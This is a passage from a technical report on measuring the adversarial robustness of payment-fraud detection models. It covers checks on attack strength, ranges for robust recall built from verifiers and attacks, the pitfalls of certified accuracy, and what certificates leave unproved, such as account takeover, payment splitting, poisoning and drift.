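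*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* later applied CAPGD and CAA to large pre-trained networks for tables. *TabAttackBench* (2025) benchmarks the attacks themselves. FraudBench added XGBoost and severe class imbalance, but not yet with the strongest constrained attacks. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) uses CaFA, the attack by Ben-Tov and colleagues, and still filters the results, reporting accuracy only on records that satisfied the mined rules after each stage. The kernel machines, an older family of models, appeared more robust than a neural network on two of three datasets, but the excluded records could have changed that result.

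### Checks before trusting a failed attack

An attack that fails any of these checks is certainly too weak, but no list of checks can prove that an attack was strong enough. An operator who owns the model can run most of the checks with little effort.

- **Run it longer.** Double the steps, generations or queries until the number of evasions stops rising. The botnet results show that a figure can hold steady at first and then collapse.
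- **Vary the budget.** Evasions should never become rarer as the budget grows. If they do, carry over the ones found at smaller budgets and improve the attack.
- **Remove the mask once.** With no mask and no budget, the attack can turn any fraud into a copy of an honest payment that the system passes. If it still fails on some frauds, the software has a fault or the search is poor.
- **Compare it with random search.** Submit many random feasible records within the budget. If any of them passes where the attack found nothing, the attack is inadequate.
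- **Use attacks that work differently.** For trees, combine an evolutionary or graph search with a decision-based attack, and leave out methods that estimate slopes. Count a fraud as evaded if any attack gets it through.
- **Enforce the rules during the search.** Report how many altered records were invalid, since a large number suggests that the attack wasted its effort.
- **Let categories change.** Confirm that the attack can actually switch a card type or device within the budget.
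- **Attack the whole system.** Include rounding, clipping, extra models and any random step, and adapt the attack to each. If the model had adversarial training, test it with an attack that played no part in the training.
- **Test it on known answers.** Run the attack on a smaller ensemble for which an exact solver can find every fraud that has an evasion, and count how many the attack misses.

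## Combining certificates and attacks into one estimate

When an attack on a flagged fraud fails, a verifier may prove that no attack within the budget could have succeeded. If it can't, nobody knows whether some alteration would have worked. An operator who runs both methods on the same frauds can sort them into certified, evaded and undecided, and state robust recall as a range.

### The order of work

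The operator first fixes the perturbation set and the decision threshold, and keeps them the same throughout. A certificate for a $20 budget and an evasion that cost $35 may both be correct, but they concern different attackers and do not belong in the same range. The work then has four steps:

1. Run the model on held-out frauds, meaning ones that played no part in training it or choosing its threshold. Any fraud that passes unaltered counts as missed.
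2. Attack the flagged frauds. One feasible record that passes settles a case, and a single run of the model confirms it.
3. Run the verifier on the frauds that survived the attack.
4. Spend the remaining time on the undecided cases, with a slower verifier or a longer attack.

Running the attack before the verifier usually saves time. Suppose the model flags 820 frauds, of which the attack can make 90 evade detection and the verifier can certify 610. The attack takes *a* seconds per fraud and the verifier *v* seconds. Frauds settled by the first method don't need the second, so attacking first takes 820a + 730v seconds and verifying first takes 820v + 210a. Attacking first is therefore faster if 610a < 90v, or if the attack takes less than about 15% of the verifier's time per fraud.

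Attacks are not always faster than verifiers. On spam web pages, Chen and colleagues needed 5.83 seconds per page for an attack and 0.40 seconds for their clique-based verifier. Their attack searched for the smallest possible evasion, so one that stopped at the first success within a fixed budget would probably have been faster. The order in which the attack and verifier are run affects only the running time, since a fraud that can evade the model cannot be correctly certified as robust.

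An operator can also use several verifiers, because a certificate from any sound one is enough. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues, 2026) runs a fast verifier first, then a slower, tighter one only on the inputs the first one fails to certify. On one network that reads handwritten digits, the fast verifier certified 14% of images and the slow one 22%. Together they certified 36%, so hardly any image can have received a certificate from both. The combination took 72 minutes, compared with 156 for the slow verifier alone. The slow verifier should in theory certify every image that the fast one does, but its calculation often failed to converge.

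The same approach suits tree ensembles. Suppose a quick bound takes two seconds per fraud and certifies 400 of the 730 survivors, and an exact solver takes five minutes for each of the other 330. Using both takes about 28 hours, compared with 61 hours for the exact solver alone.

### A range for 1,000 frauds

Suppose an operator tests a model on 1,000 held-out frauds and gets these results:

| Result | Frauds | Does the model flag the best alteration? |
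|---|---|---|
| Missed without any alteration | 180 | no |
| Flagged, then evaded by an attack | 90 | no |
| Flagged and certified | 610 | yes |
| Flagged but undecided | 120 | unknown |

Ordinary recall is 82%. Robust recall is lowest if every undecided fraud has an evasion and highest if none does:

610 / 1,000 ≤ robust recall ≤ (610 + 120) / 1,000.

So the share lies between 61% and 73%. This range is certain for these 1,000 frauds if the verifier is sound. But the operator cares about frauds in general, and another 1,000 would have given slightly different counts. The standard error of a share p among n frauds is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 1.5 percentage points at 61% and 1.4 at 73%. Extending the range by 1.96 standard errors at each end gives roughly 58% to 76%, with 95% confidence.

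This calculation assumes the frauds are independent draws from those the model will face. Fraud may change after release, which no sampling formula can account for. Frauds also tend to come in groups, since one gang may make dozens of nearly identical payments. If the 1,000 frauds came from 200 campaigns of equal size, and all the frauds in a campaign had the same result, the effective sample would be 200 and the range would widen to about 54% to 79%.

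Very small samples are almost useless for estimating robust recall. The CCFD test sets that Zeng and colleagues used contained only about ten frauds each. If six out of ten were certified and one was undecided, an exact binomial calculation would put robust recall between 26% and 93%.

### What narrows the range

The range from 58% to 76% spans 18 points, of which 12 come from undecided frauds and about six from sampling error. A tighter verifier raises the lower end by certifying more frauds, and a stronger attack reduces the upper end by finding more frauds that can evade detection. If further work certifies 70 of the 120 undecided frauds and finds successful attacks on 30, the range for the test set shrinks to 68–70%, or about 65–73% with sampling error.

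Collecting more frauds reduces only the sampling error. With 4,000 frauds and the same proportions, 480 cases would be undecided instead of 120, and the range would still be about 59% to 74%. Lowering the budget would probably settle more cases, but the result would describe a weaker attacker. Reporting the midpoint, 67%, doesn't help either, because nothing suggests that half of the undecided frauds are robust.

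The undecided cases that the verifier settles first are likely to be the easy ones, so extrapolating from them to the rest may also be misleading. A random sample avoids this. Suppose the operator picks 30 of the 120 undecided frauds at random, runs an exact solver on each until it finishes, and finds that 21 are robust. Then, with 95% confidence, between 51% and 85% of the 120 are robust, which puts robust recall on the test set between 67% and 71%. That range is a statistical estimate, unlike the proven minimum of 61%. The method works only if all 30 runs finish.

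The certified share can be low because of the verifier rather than the network. Maleki and colleagues point out that a network trained to do well under one kind of bound may do badly under another. An operator who used certified training should therefore include a verifier that uses the same kind of bound as the training.

Running the verifier on the 90 evaded frauds is also worthwhile, because a certificate for any of them would reveal a bug or a mismatch between the two tools' perturbation sets. This check cannot narrow the range.

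### The same estimate in money

Robust recall counts a $15 fraud and a $2,000 fraud equally. To estimate losses, the operator can weight each fraud by its amount. With some invented averages, the example looks like this:

| Result | Frauds | Average amount | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | 180 | $250 | $45,000 |
| Evaded | 90 | $900 | $81,000 |
| Certified | 610 | $300 | $183,000 |
| Undecided | 120 | $700 | $84,000 |

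The frauds total $393,000. The model stops at least 47% of that value and at most 68%. Both percentages are lower than those by count because the certified payments are smaller on average. Real data could show the same pattern if the operator uses a budget that grows with the fraudster's gain, since larger payments then have larger perturbation sets.

A fraudster who cuts the amount to get a payment through steals less. Suppose the 90 evasions reduced the average payment from $900 to $600. The attack then demonstrates a loss of $54,000 instead of $81,000. Adding the missed frauds brings the demonstrated loss to $99,000. If no fraudster can raise the amount, the loss could be as high as $210,000, because better alterations might get all the evaded and undecided payments through in full.

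Estimating in dollars also changes which undecided cases to settle first. If ten of the 120 account for half of the $84,000, settling those ten removes half of the uncertainty that undecided cases cause.

Sampling error is usually larger when the estimate is measured in money rather than as a share of frauds, because a few big payments can account for much of the total. The formula for shares doesn't apply here, but the operator can use the bootstrap, which means drawing 1,000 frauds at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and recalculating both ends of the range. After doing this thousands of times, the operator takes the 2.5th percentile of the lower ends and the 97.5th percentile of the upper ends.

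### Why the figure must be computed on frauds

If 0.17% of payments are fraudulent, a model that passes every payment has a certified accuracy of 99.83% at every budget, even an unlimited one. If the model in the example wrongly blocks 1% of honest payments, then out of a million payments it correctly passes 988,317 honest ones and flags 1,037 of the 1,700 frauds with a certificate. Even if the verifier certified every honest payment that passes, the model's certified accuracy would be only 98.9%, so an operator who ranked the two models by certified accuracy would choose the one that stops no fraud.

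Certified accuracy comes mostly from honest payments, but certificates for those payments have little value here. They prove that no alteration would get an honest payment blocked, and customers have no reason to try to get their own payments blocked.

*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) contains a less extreme example of this problem. Chen, Wang and colleagues trained random forests on ijcnn1, a dataset about misfires in which 90.5% of test records are normal. Their robust forest looked by far the most robust, needing an average change of 0.111 to alter its decision, against 0.028 for an ordinary forest. But its accuracy was 92.3%, only slightly higher than that of a model that always answers "normal". From the accuracy and the false positive rate, we calculate that it caught about 19% of misfires, while the ordinary forest caught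 about 92%. Chen, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the robust forest rarely predicts a misfire.

Giving both classes equal weight only partly solves the problem. *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* reports a balanced certified accuracy, which corrects for how common each class is. If that means averaging the certified accuracy of the two classes, a model that approves everyone scores 50% at every attack budget. On the paper's credit data, the stump ensemble scored 74.1% with no alterations. When an attacker could change one category and move the numerical features by a distance of 0.25, it scored 47.7%, which would be worse than approving everyone.

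### Curves over budgets

Comparing models at a single budget can favour the wrong one. Suppose the budget in the 1,000-fraud example was $20, and the operator compares the model from that example, A, with a model B that relies less on fields the fraudster can change. The table gives invented ranges for both models' robust recall on the test set.

| Budget | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 82% | 75% |
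| $5 | 74–79% | 72–74% |
| $20 | 61–73% | 66–71% |
| $100 | 20–38% | 60–67% |

At an attack budget of $5, model A is at least as good as model B. At $20 the ranges overlap, so the test cannot show which is better, and at $100 model B is clearly better. An operator who tested only the $5 budget would choose A and could lose heavily to fraudsters willing to spend $100.

Plotting the lower and upper ends at every budget gives two curves. They meet at a budget of zero, where both equal ordinary recall. Neither curve should rise as the budget grows, because a certificate for $20 also covers $5, and an evasion that costs $5 is within a $20 budget. If the tools return bounds on r*, the smallest change that flips a decision, the operator can draw the curves without further runs. At budget ε, the lower curve is the share of all frauds that are flagged and certified to at least ε. The upper curve is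 the share of all frauds that are flagged and have no known evasion costing ε or less.

The most informative budgets are those at which a new alteration becomes affordable. At the prices Kireev and colleagues assumed for IEEE-CIS, a fraudster with $10 can make only the same changes as one with $1, but a fraudster with $20 can also change the card. A curve for that model would be flat from $1 to $10 and might drop sharply at $20.

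Fraud records combine numbers and categories, so one budget axis may not be enough. The stump-ensemble paper varies two budgets separately. These are some of its balanced certified accuracies on the credit data:

| Categories that can change | Numerical distance 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.1% | 67.3% | 57.1% | 53.4% |
| 1 | 52.7% | 41.7% | 37.1% | 34.7% |
| 2 | 29.3% | 23.8% | 16.8% | 13.0% |

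Allowing one category to change lowers the figure by 21.4 points, slightly more than allowing the numerical features to move by 1.5. A curve plotted against numerical distance alone would not show the largest weakness.

Attacks alone give an operator only the upper curve. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) tested CAA, which combines a gradient attack with an evolutionary search, on Lending Club loans. One network's accuracy under attack was 36.5% at a budget of 0.25, 26.9% at 0.5 and 26.2% at 1.0. The curve is nearly flat between the last two budgets, but the paper's results can't show why. The remaining loans may be robust, or the attack may make poor use of a larger budget. A lower curve close to 26% would have supported the first explanation.

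### Moving the threshold

Lowering the alarm threshold raises certified recall, because an altered fraud then has to reach a lower score to pass. It also blocks more honest customers. A verifier that returns the lowest score it can guarantee, and not just a yes or no, lets the operator calculate certified recall at every threshold from one run. In this invented example, there are 170 frauds among 100,000 payments:

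| Threshold | Certified recall | Certified frauds | Honest payments blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 104 | 998 |
| 0.3 | 68% | 116 | 1,997 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 131 | 5,990 |

Moving from 0.5 to 0.3 blocks about 84 more honest customers for each additional certified fraud, and moving from 0.3 to 0.1 blocks about 261. The operator can compare these numbers with the costs of a missed fraud and a false alarm. The benefit of certifying a fraud is protection against a possible loss, since it may be one that nobody would have altered successfully anyway.

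Certified recall can mislead in the opposite direction from certified accuracy, because a model that blocks every payment has a certified recall of 100%. An operator should therefore compare models at thresholds that give them the same false positive rate, or at least report that rate next to certified recall.

Training for robustness can have a similar drawback. Chen, Wang and colleagues trained 19 models to detect spam links on Twitter, each with different assumptions about how much a spammer could change features that are cheap or expensive to alter. The best of them raised the average cost of evasion by a factor of 10.6, but its false positive rate was 4.09%, compared with 0.89% for ordinary training. Another model's evasion cost was about 2% lower (0.104 instead of 0.106 on their scale), but its false positive rate was 2.65%, so it would block 1,440 fewer people per 100,000 honest users.

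Assuming a stronger attacker did not reliably help. Within one group of models, making the allowed changes four times as large as in the mildest setting raised the false positive rate from 2.05% to 9.62% and lowered the evasion cost from 0.099 to 0.034.

### Published studies with both kinds of result

Few studies report certificates and attacks for the same model on tabular data, and none discussed here reports both certified recall and recall under attack for a payment-fraud model at the same budget. Chen and colleagues provide the clearest comparison, though they measured distances instead of recall. For boosted trees on several datasets, they report the average size of the smallest change an attack found that alters a prediction, the true average minimum from an exact solver, and the average distance their faster verifier could certify. All features run from 0 to 1.

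| Dataset | Attack | Exact | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam web pages, ordinary training | 0.027 | 0.00076 | 0.0005 |
| Spam web pages, robust training | 0.048 | 0.015 | 0.011 |
| Diabetes | 0.064 | 0.049 | 0.042 |
| Breast cancer | 0.221 | 0.210 | 0.208 |

On breast cancer data, the three figures nearly agree. On spam pages with ordinary training, the attack's figure is about 36 times the true figure and the certified figure is two thirds of the true figure, so nearly all the uncertainty came from the weak attack. At most 7.6% of the pages can be robust to a change of 0.01, since a larger share would push the exact average above its value of 0.00076. An operator who had only the attack's average might have thought this model was fairly safe against changes of that size.

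Chen, Wang and colleagues also used an exact solver in their Twitter tests, so there is no gap between attack and certificate for each link they examined. However, they report average evasion costs, which are not enough to calculate robust recall. An average of 0.1 could mean that every spam link has an evasion cost of 0.1, or that half have a cost of 0 and half have a cost of 0.2. At a budget of 0.05, all the links would be robust in the first case and only half in the second.

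A verifier with many false alarms can still give a good overall estimate. Calzavara and colleagues found this when they tested TreeCert, their verifier for single decision trees, on the House dataset. A relatively high share of its alarms were false, but its bound on the error rate under attack was within 0.01 of the true value. Similarly, if a verifier wrongly refuses to certify ten robust frauds out of 1,000, certified recall is only one percentage point too low.

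In later work on boosted trees, whose data included spam pages, Calzavara and colleagues counted timeouts as non-robust for the lower bound and robust for the upper bound, as in the 1,000-fraud example.

Gaps were wider in other studies. On the digit images that Maleki and colleagues tested, certificates covered 36% and the attack set an upper bound of 48%, a gap of 12 points. In the study of traffic-aware smoothing for intrusion detectors, gaps reached 30 points. Neither figure reliably predicts the gap for a fraud model, because the gap depends on the verifier, the attack and the budget.

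The evidence on fraud comes from Zeng and colleagues, who ran only attacks. Their two attacks on XGBoost gave very different scores on CCFD, so even the upper end of a range can be far too high when it depends on a single attack. Studies that certify models on tables with both numbers and categories, such as *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, give the lower end for their data but report no attack results in those tests. An operator will therefore have to measure the gap between the two ends on its own model.

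### Statistical guarantees against one attack

Some statistical methods give a guarantee without a verifier. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *PROSAC*, test whether a particular attack succeeds on more than a chosen share of all inputs, including those outside the test set. They fix the attack, its budget and its distance measure, but allow the attacker to choose the other settings, such as the number of steps. The risk for a given group of settings λ is

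R(λ) = the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly before the attack and wrongly after it.

They call a model (α, ζ)-safe if a statistical test concludes that R(λ) is at most α for every λ in a finite list, and the test has at most a probability ζ of reaching that conclusion when it is false. The test works as follows:

1. Run the attack, with each group of settings, on n records that played no part in training.
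2. For each group, calculate a p-value, which limits how likely so few successes would be if the true risk were above α.
3. Take the largest p-value, and declare the model safe if it is no greater than ζ.

Using the largest p-value means the model must pass under every group of settings. If one group is too dangerous, the model will wrongly pass the test for that group with a probability of at most ζ, however many other groups there are. Because trying every group takes a long time, Feng and colleagues use an optimisation method to search for the worst one, and lower the p-value threshold for passing to allow for errors in the search.

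Suppose a single attack, at its most effective settings, accounts for the 90 evasions in the 1,000-fraud example, so the observed risk is 9%. With α = 10% and ζ = 5%, the values Feng and colleagues use, the p-value is about 0.43. The model fails because the observed risk is not far enough below 10% to rule out a true risk above 10%. At α = 12%, the p-value is below 0.01 and the model passes.

This definition of risk is unsuitable for fraud because it ignores the 180 frauds that the model missed before any attack. A model that approves every payment would have a risk of zero on frauds and would qualify as safe. Feng and colleagues say that the method extends to other measures of loss, so an operator could also count the missed frauds. The observed risk would then be 27%, and the model would qualify as safe at α = 31%. With 95% confidence, the model would catch at least 69% of frauds under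 this attack, whichever of the listed settings the fraudster chose.

The 69% is higher than the 58% at the bottom of the combined range because the 69% covers only one attack. If a different attack succeeded on all 120 undecided frauds, robust recall on the test set would be 61%, but the PROSAC result would stay the same. Adding more attacks would make the test stricter, but it would still give no guarantee against an attack that was left out.

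Feng and colleagues tested PROSAC on image classifiers, using 1,000 photographs and four types of attack. PROSAC needs only the model's outputs, apart from what the attack requires, so it could be useful for a model too large to verify. It can be too cautious, because it limits the chance of declaring an unsafe model safe but not the chance of failing a safe one.

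## What a valid certificate leaves unproved

If the verifier is sound, a certificate proves that the model gives the same decision throughout a perturbation set. It does not show that the decision is right, that nobody has tampered with the input, or that the share of certified cases will hold next year. A manager who hears that a verifier certified 61% of the bank's test frauds may wrongly draw any of these conclusions.

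### Certified mistakes

A verifier can certify a wrong decision. Suppose a fraudster steals a phone that the bank recognises and uses it to pay $400 from a 10-day-old account. The four-tree model gives this payment a score of −0.8, so it passes. If the amount can range from $200 to $600 and the account age from 10 to 70 days, no version of this payment scores above −0.8. The verifier therefore correctly certifies that the decision to pass holds across those ranges, even though the payment is fraudulent.

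A certificate can be valid even when the model's decision is wrong. This does little harm before launch, because the operator knows which test payments are frauds and certified recall counts only the ones the model flagged. After launch, nobody knows whether a payment is fraudulent when it arrives. In a million payments with 1,700 frauds, a model with 82% recall misses 306. Suppose the model's decision to pass the payment is certified for 200 of those. A bank that skipped its later checks on certified payments would skip them for these 200 frauds.

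In their 2025 position paper, Cullen and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a smoothed classifier returns the same answer for every input, always with a probability of 0.75. At a noise level of 0.5, every input gets a certified radius of 0.34, even though the classifier has learned nothing about how inputs differ, like a model that approves every payment.

A certificate may still be some evidence that a prediction is correct. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which models trained for robustness tended to be more accurate on inputs where they were locally robust. An operator can check this on its own data by comparing the fraud rates of certified and uncertified payments that passed. The result would be a statistic about one period rather than a proof.

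### Altered payments that carry certificates

In the three-tree example, the system blocks a €620 payment made abroad to a new merchant, but passes it at €350 or less. If the fraudster cuts the amount to €300, the payment passes and would still pass after any further change of up to €50, so a verifier can certify it for that budget. The certified budget grows as the fraudster moves further from the original amount, reaching €200 for a payment of €150.

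Theorem 1 in the position paper by Cullen and colleagues shows that, in general, a certificate of size ε for an input x does not by itself establish whether anyone has attacked x, because the certified decision may be correct or incorrect. The certificate bounds the distance from x to the nearest input with a different decision. That nearest input is an evasion if x is a flagged fraud, but it may be a version the system would have flagged if x is a fraud that someone has already altered.

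A theorem by Mangal and colleagues seems to contradict this. They consider a model that abstains whenever it cannot certify an input for a budget ε, and prove that any input on which it does not abstain "is not an adversarial example". The proof takes three steps:

1. The attacker can change an input by at most ε, so the original lies within ε of the input that arrived.
2. The certificate guarantees that every input within ε gets the same decision.
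3. The original would therefore have got the same decision, and the alteration achieved nothing.

Both theorems are correct. The one by Mangal and colleagues assumes that the attacker stays within the budget, but the fraudster above changed the amount by €320, and the certificate covered changes of only up to €50. Even when the assumption holds, a certified payment may be a fraud that the attacker altered. The theorem shows only that the fraud would also have passed unaltered.

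The first step also assumes that distance is the same in both directions, which is not true of prices or of rules about what an attacker can do. For example, accounts only get older. If a payment arrives from a 60-day-old account, a live check has to cover younger ages, because the attacker may have let the account age before using it. A perturbation set built for testing known frauds covers older ages instead, so an operator cannot reuse it unchanged on incoming payments.

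In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) deliberately produced misclassified images that still received certificates. Against randomized smoothing, their attack adjusts an image until most of its noisy copies get the same wrong label, which makes the certified radius large. The attack drops the usual limit on distance from the original image and penalises changes that look rough or alter the colours, so the picture still looks natural. Whenever the smoothed classifier did not abstain on the original image, the less restricted version of the attack produced a misclassified image.

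The table gives the average certified radius for natural and altered images.

| Images | Noise level σ | Natural | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

In all the CIFAR-10 tests, the attacked images had larger average certified radii than the natural images, so an operator who treated a large radius as a sign of a clean input would, on average, have trusted the attacked images more. The same was true in only one of the three ImageNet tests. To save time, Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong labels on ImageNet, so a fuller search might have found larger radii.

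Fraudsters have an easier task than this, because nobody looks at most payments and an altered record does not have to resemble the original. An operator should therefore never treat a certificate as a reason to release a payment. Using a missing certificate as a reason for review is safer, though Mangal and colleagues note that attackers can exploit failed checks to make a model less useful.

### Changes that should alter the decision

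A model can fail by keeping its decision when its input changes in a way that matters to the task, although robustness research usually treats a changed decision as the failure. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) found this problem in several kinds of network and called it excessive invariance in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define a distance that helps to separate the two failures. For an input x, let ε* be the size of the smallest change that alters its true label, whereas r* concerns the model's decision. If the model is right about x, there are two ways for it to go wrong nearby:

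- If r* is smaller than ε*, someone can change the decision without changing the truth, which is ordinary evasion.
- If r* is larger than ε*, someone can change the truth without changing the decision.

A certificate with a radius larger than ε* therefore proves that the model makes a mistake somewhere in the perturbation set.

Tramèr and colleagues showed this with a handwritten-digit classifier whose certificates guaranteed 87% accuracy when every pixel could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They altered images within that limit to try to turn one digit into another, such as a 3 into a 5, and asked 40 people to label the results. On 100 images altered by a program, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched the people's on only 63%. On 50 images that one of the researchers altered by hand, its label matched the people's on 12%. Tramèr and colleagues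 call the proof "mathematically correct", but the limit allowed changes large enough to make the original labels wrong.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that classifiers trained to resist small changes were more vulnerable than undefended ones to changes that alter an input's meaning. In tests by Tramèr and colleagues, an undefended network agreed with people on 51% of the digits whose meaning had changed within a perturbation budget of 0.4, while a network designed to be robust agreed on 8%. They also prove that finding a distance measure under which small changes never cross a true class boundary is as hard as solving the classification task itself, so choosing a different distance measure is not an easy fix.

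Changing the amount of a fraudulent transaction doesn't make it legitimate, because the cardholder still hasn't authorised it. If a model flags a fraud, the operator therefore wants it to keep flagging that fraud when the amount changes. This is simpler than digit recognition, where changing enough pixels turns a 3 into a 5 and the model's decision should change too.

A valid certificate proves that a model's decision would stay the same under certain changes, but for honest payments that may not be desirable. Suppose a customer regularly buys from a pharmacy for €40, and a verifier certifies that the payment would pass with any device, email address and delivery address. Changes to these three details are typical signs that someone else has taken over the account, and the certificate proves that the model would pass the payment despite them. An operator who selects models by certified accuracy,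 most of which comes from honest payments, therefore favours models that disregard these signs.

Lending has a similar problem. Applicants exaggerate their income, so a lender might want a model that refuses an applicant at a stated income of $30,000 to also refuse them at any stated income up to $60,000. But the model would then refuse an otherwise identical applicant who really earns $60,000. The lender can avoid this by checking income against payslips or tax records and treating the verified figure as a feature the applicant cannot falsify.

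This distinction also matters for the main theorem in favour of certificates. Mangal and colleagues prove that verified accuracy on unaltered data is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack within the budget:

verified accuracy on D ≤ accuracy on D′,

where D is the distribution of original inputs and D′ is any version of it that the attacker can produce. They assume that inputs with different true labels are at least 2ε apart and that no change within the budget alters a true label. Mangal and colleagues call these assumptions mild and cite evidence that standard datasets satisfy the first.

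Payment records probably do not fully separate fraudsters from honest customers, since an honest new customer and a fraudster can submit identical ones. Certified recall is still a valid lower bound for frauds altered within the budget, because the proof needs the true label to stay the same when the attacker alters an input, and an altered fraud is still a fraud. The bound does not protect honest customers whose payments look the same from being flagged.

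### Frauds outside the perturbation set

Local certificates cover changes an attacker could make to a known record. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) argue in *FRAUD-RLA* that card fraud is different because someone with a stolen card has no original payment to alter and can freely choose the amount, merchant and time. The fraudster cannot change fixed facts about the card and usually does not know the features that the bank computes from the card's history. They designed an attack for these conditions that learns by trial which payments pass, though the fraudster may lose a card with each failed trial.

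Certificates around last quarter's frauds might not cover any of the payments a fraudster would choose. An operator could cover those payments by holding the card's features and history constant and letting the fields the fraudster controls take any feasible values, but few frauds would get a certificate for such a large set. If the owner has not yet reported the theft, nothing in the card's history points to fraud.

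**Account takeover.** A mask freezes account age, past payments and known devices because fraudsters can't edit the bank's records. But someone who takes over an existing account gets a good set of records without editing anything. Takeovers also undermine budgets that add up the prices of separate changes. At $3.50 a month, ageing an account from 10 to 1,500 days would cost about $174, so a certificate for a $100 budget need not cover it. If stolen login details for an account of that age sell for $60, a fraudster can make the same change within the budget and get a long payment history too. An operator should include takeovers in the perturbation set and price each one as a whole.

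A correct certificate doesn't rule out evasion by splitting a payment, because it covers only one payment. Suppose a rule flags payments above $800 from accounts no more than 30 days old. A fraudster who cuts a $2,000 payment to $800 to get it past the rule gives up $1,200. If the fraudster's budget is $1,000, counting lost gains as a cost, and only the amount can change, a verifier would certify the payment. But the fraudster can instead make three payments of about $667, all of which pass, and lose nothing.

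Features such as the number of payments in the last 24 hours help to catch splitting, but they change with every payment. A verifier could in principle use one copy of the model for each payment, update these features from copy to copy, and prove that the system flags one of the payments before losses reach a chosen limit. Each extra payment would make verification take longer. Lunghi and colleagues discuss features built from a card's history but do not measure splitting or account takeover, so their paper does not show how much fraud an operator would miss without these features.

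**Poisoned training data.** Fraudsters can influence a model before anyone verifies it. Suppose a gang makes thousands of small payments from new devices and disputes none of them. The bank labels the payments honest, and after retraining, the model treats new devices as less suspicious. Verification results for the retrained model would still be correct, even though the gang had influenced its training.

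A guarantee against poisoning has to cover the training process itself. In *Robustness Certificates for Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, Taheri, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2025) treat training as a system that changes step by step, and use a method from control theory to find how much poisoning it can tolerate while the final model stays safe. Their guarantee holds with a stated level of confidence. The framework, which they tested on images, also covers attacks on the finished model. The method applies to gradient-based training, so it does not carry over directly to tree ensembles.

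**Missing data.** Decisions can also change without an attack. If the service that identifies devices fails, the system may fill the field with a default value outside the perturbation set the certificate covers. *Counterfactual Fragility Certificates* (Cenacchi, Cao and Yang, 2026) tests for this by replacing groups of features with neutral values, one group after another, and recording when the decision changes. On seven tabular datasets, reviewing the 20% of cases the paper's score ranked most fragile found 88.9% of the confident but brittle predictions, compared with at most 37.4% when cases were ranked by confidence and similar scores.

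Cenacchi and colleagues say their "certificates" are not formal guarantees. Their search removes the most influential group first and can miss a smaller combination that would change the decision. An operator buying a tool that issues "certificates" should ask what they prove and not count results like these towards certified recall.

### New frauds that differ from old ones

The data a model receives change over time, which researchers call drift. Sometimes only the inputs change, as when more customers shop by phone. In concept drift, the relationship between inputs and labels changes, so a kind of payment that used to be safe may now be likely to be fraud. An old certificate remains true under either change, but its certified recall can become a poor forecast of recall on new data.

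A change in the mix of frauds is enough. In this invented example, the model and its certified share for each type of fraud stay the same:

| Type of fraud | Certified share | Last quarter: frauds | Certified | This quarter: frauds | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New accounts | 80% | 700 | 560 | 300 | 240 |
| Account takeovers | 17% | 300 | 50 | 700 | 117 |
| All | | 1,000 | 610 | 1,000 | 357 |

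Certified recall falls from 61% to 36%. Deploying the model could cause such a shift, because fraudsters have a reason to move to whatever it handles badly.

Payment data change over time. Lucas, Portier and colleagues (2019), in *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection*, trained classifiers to tell which day a shop payment came from. The easier it was to tell two days apart, the more the data had shifted between them, and the pattern followed weekends and holidays. An operator whose test frauds all come from ordinary weeks might therefore get a poor forecast for December. Some changes are much larger. *Comparative Evaluation of Anomaly Detection Methods for Fraud Detection* (2023) used 192 million online payments from a French bank, with training data from 2018 and test data from 2020, after Covid-19 had changed how people paid online.

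The harm that drift does to a model varies widely. A severe case comes from Elliptic, a dataset of Bitcoin transactions. Khaleghpour (2026, *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks*) trained a random forest on early transactions. Its average precision, which summarises how well it ranks illicit transactions above legal ones, was 0.925 in the next period and 0.537 in the one after that. Drift in fraudsters' behaviour may not explain the whole drop, because the share of illicit transactions also fell, from 8.6% to 4.6%, which lowers average precision even if the model ranks equally well.

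In *EasyDGL* (2023), every model tested did badly from the time a dark market closed, and the closure appears to be an important cause. One model's F1 score for illicit transactions fell from 0.520 to 0.005 while its accuracy rose from 83.3% to 85.6%, so an operator watching accuracy would have thought the model was improving.

Credit models also get worse over time. In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Rahman and Tabassum (2026) studied 1.35 million loans issued between 2007 and 2018. They measured AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, which is 0.5 for random guessing. An XGBoost model trained on loans from before 2010 and never retrained averaged 0.608 over the next nine years, compared with 0.661 for models retrained every year. The retrained models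 may also have had more training data, so drift might explain only part of the gap. Each retraining produces a new model that the old certificates don't cover.

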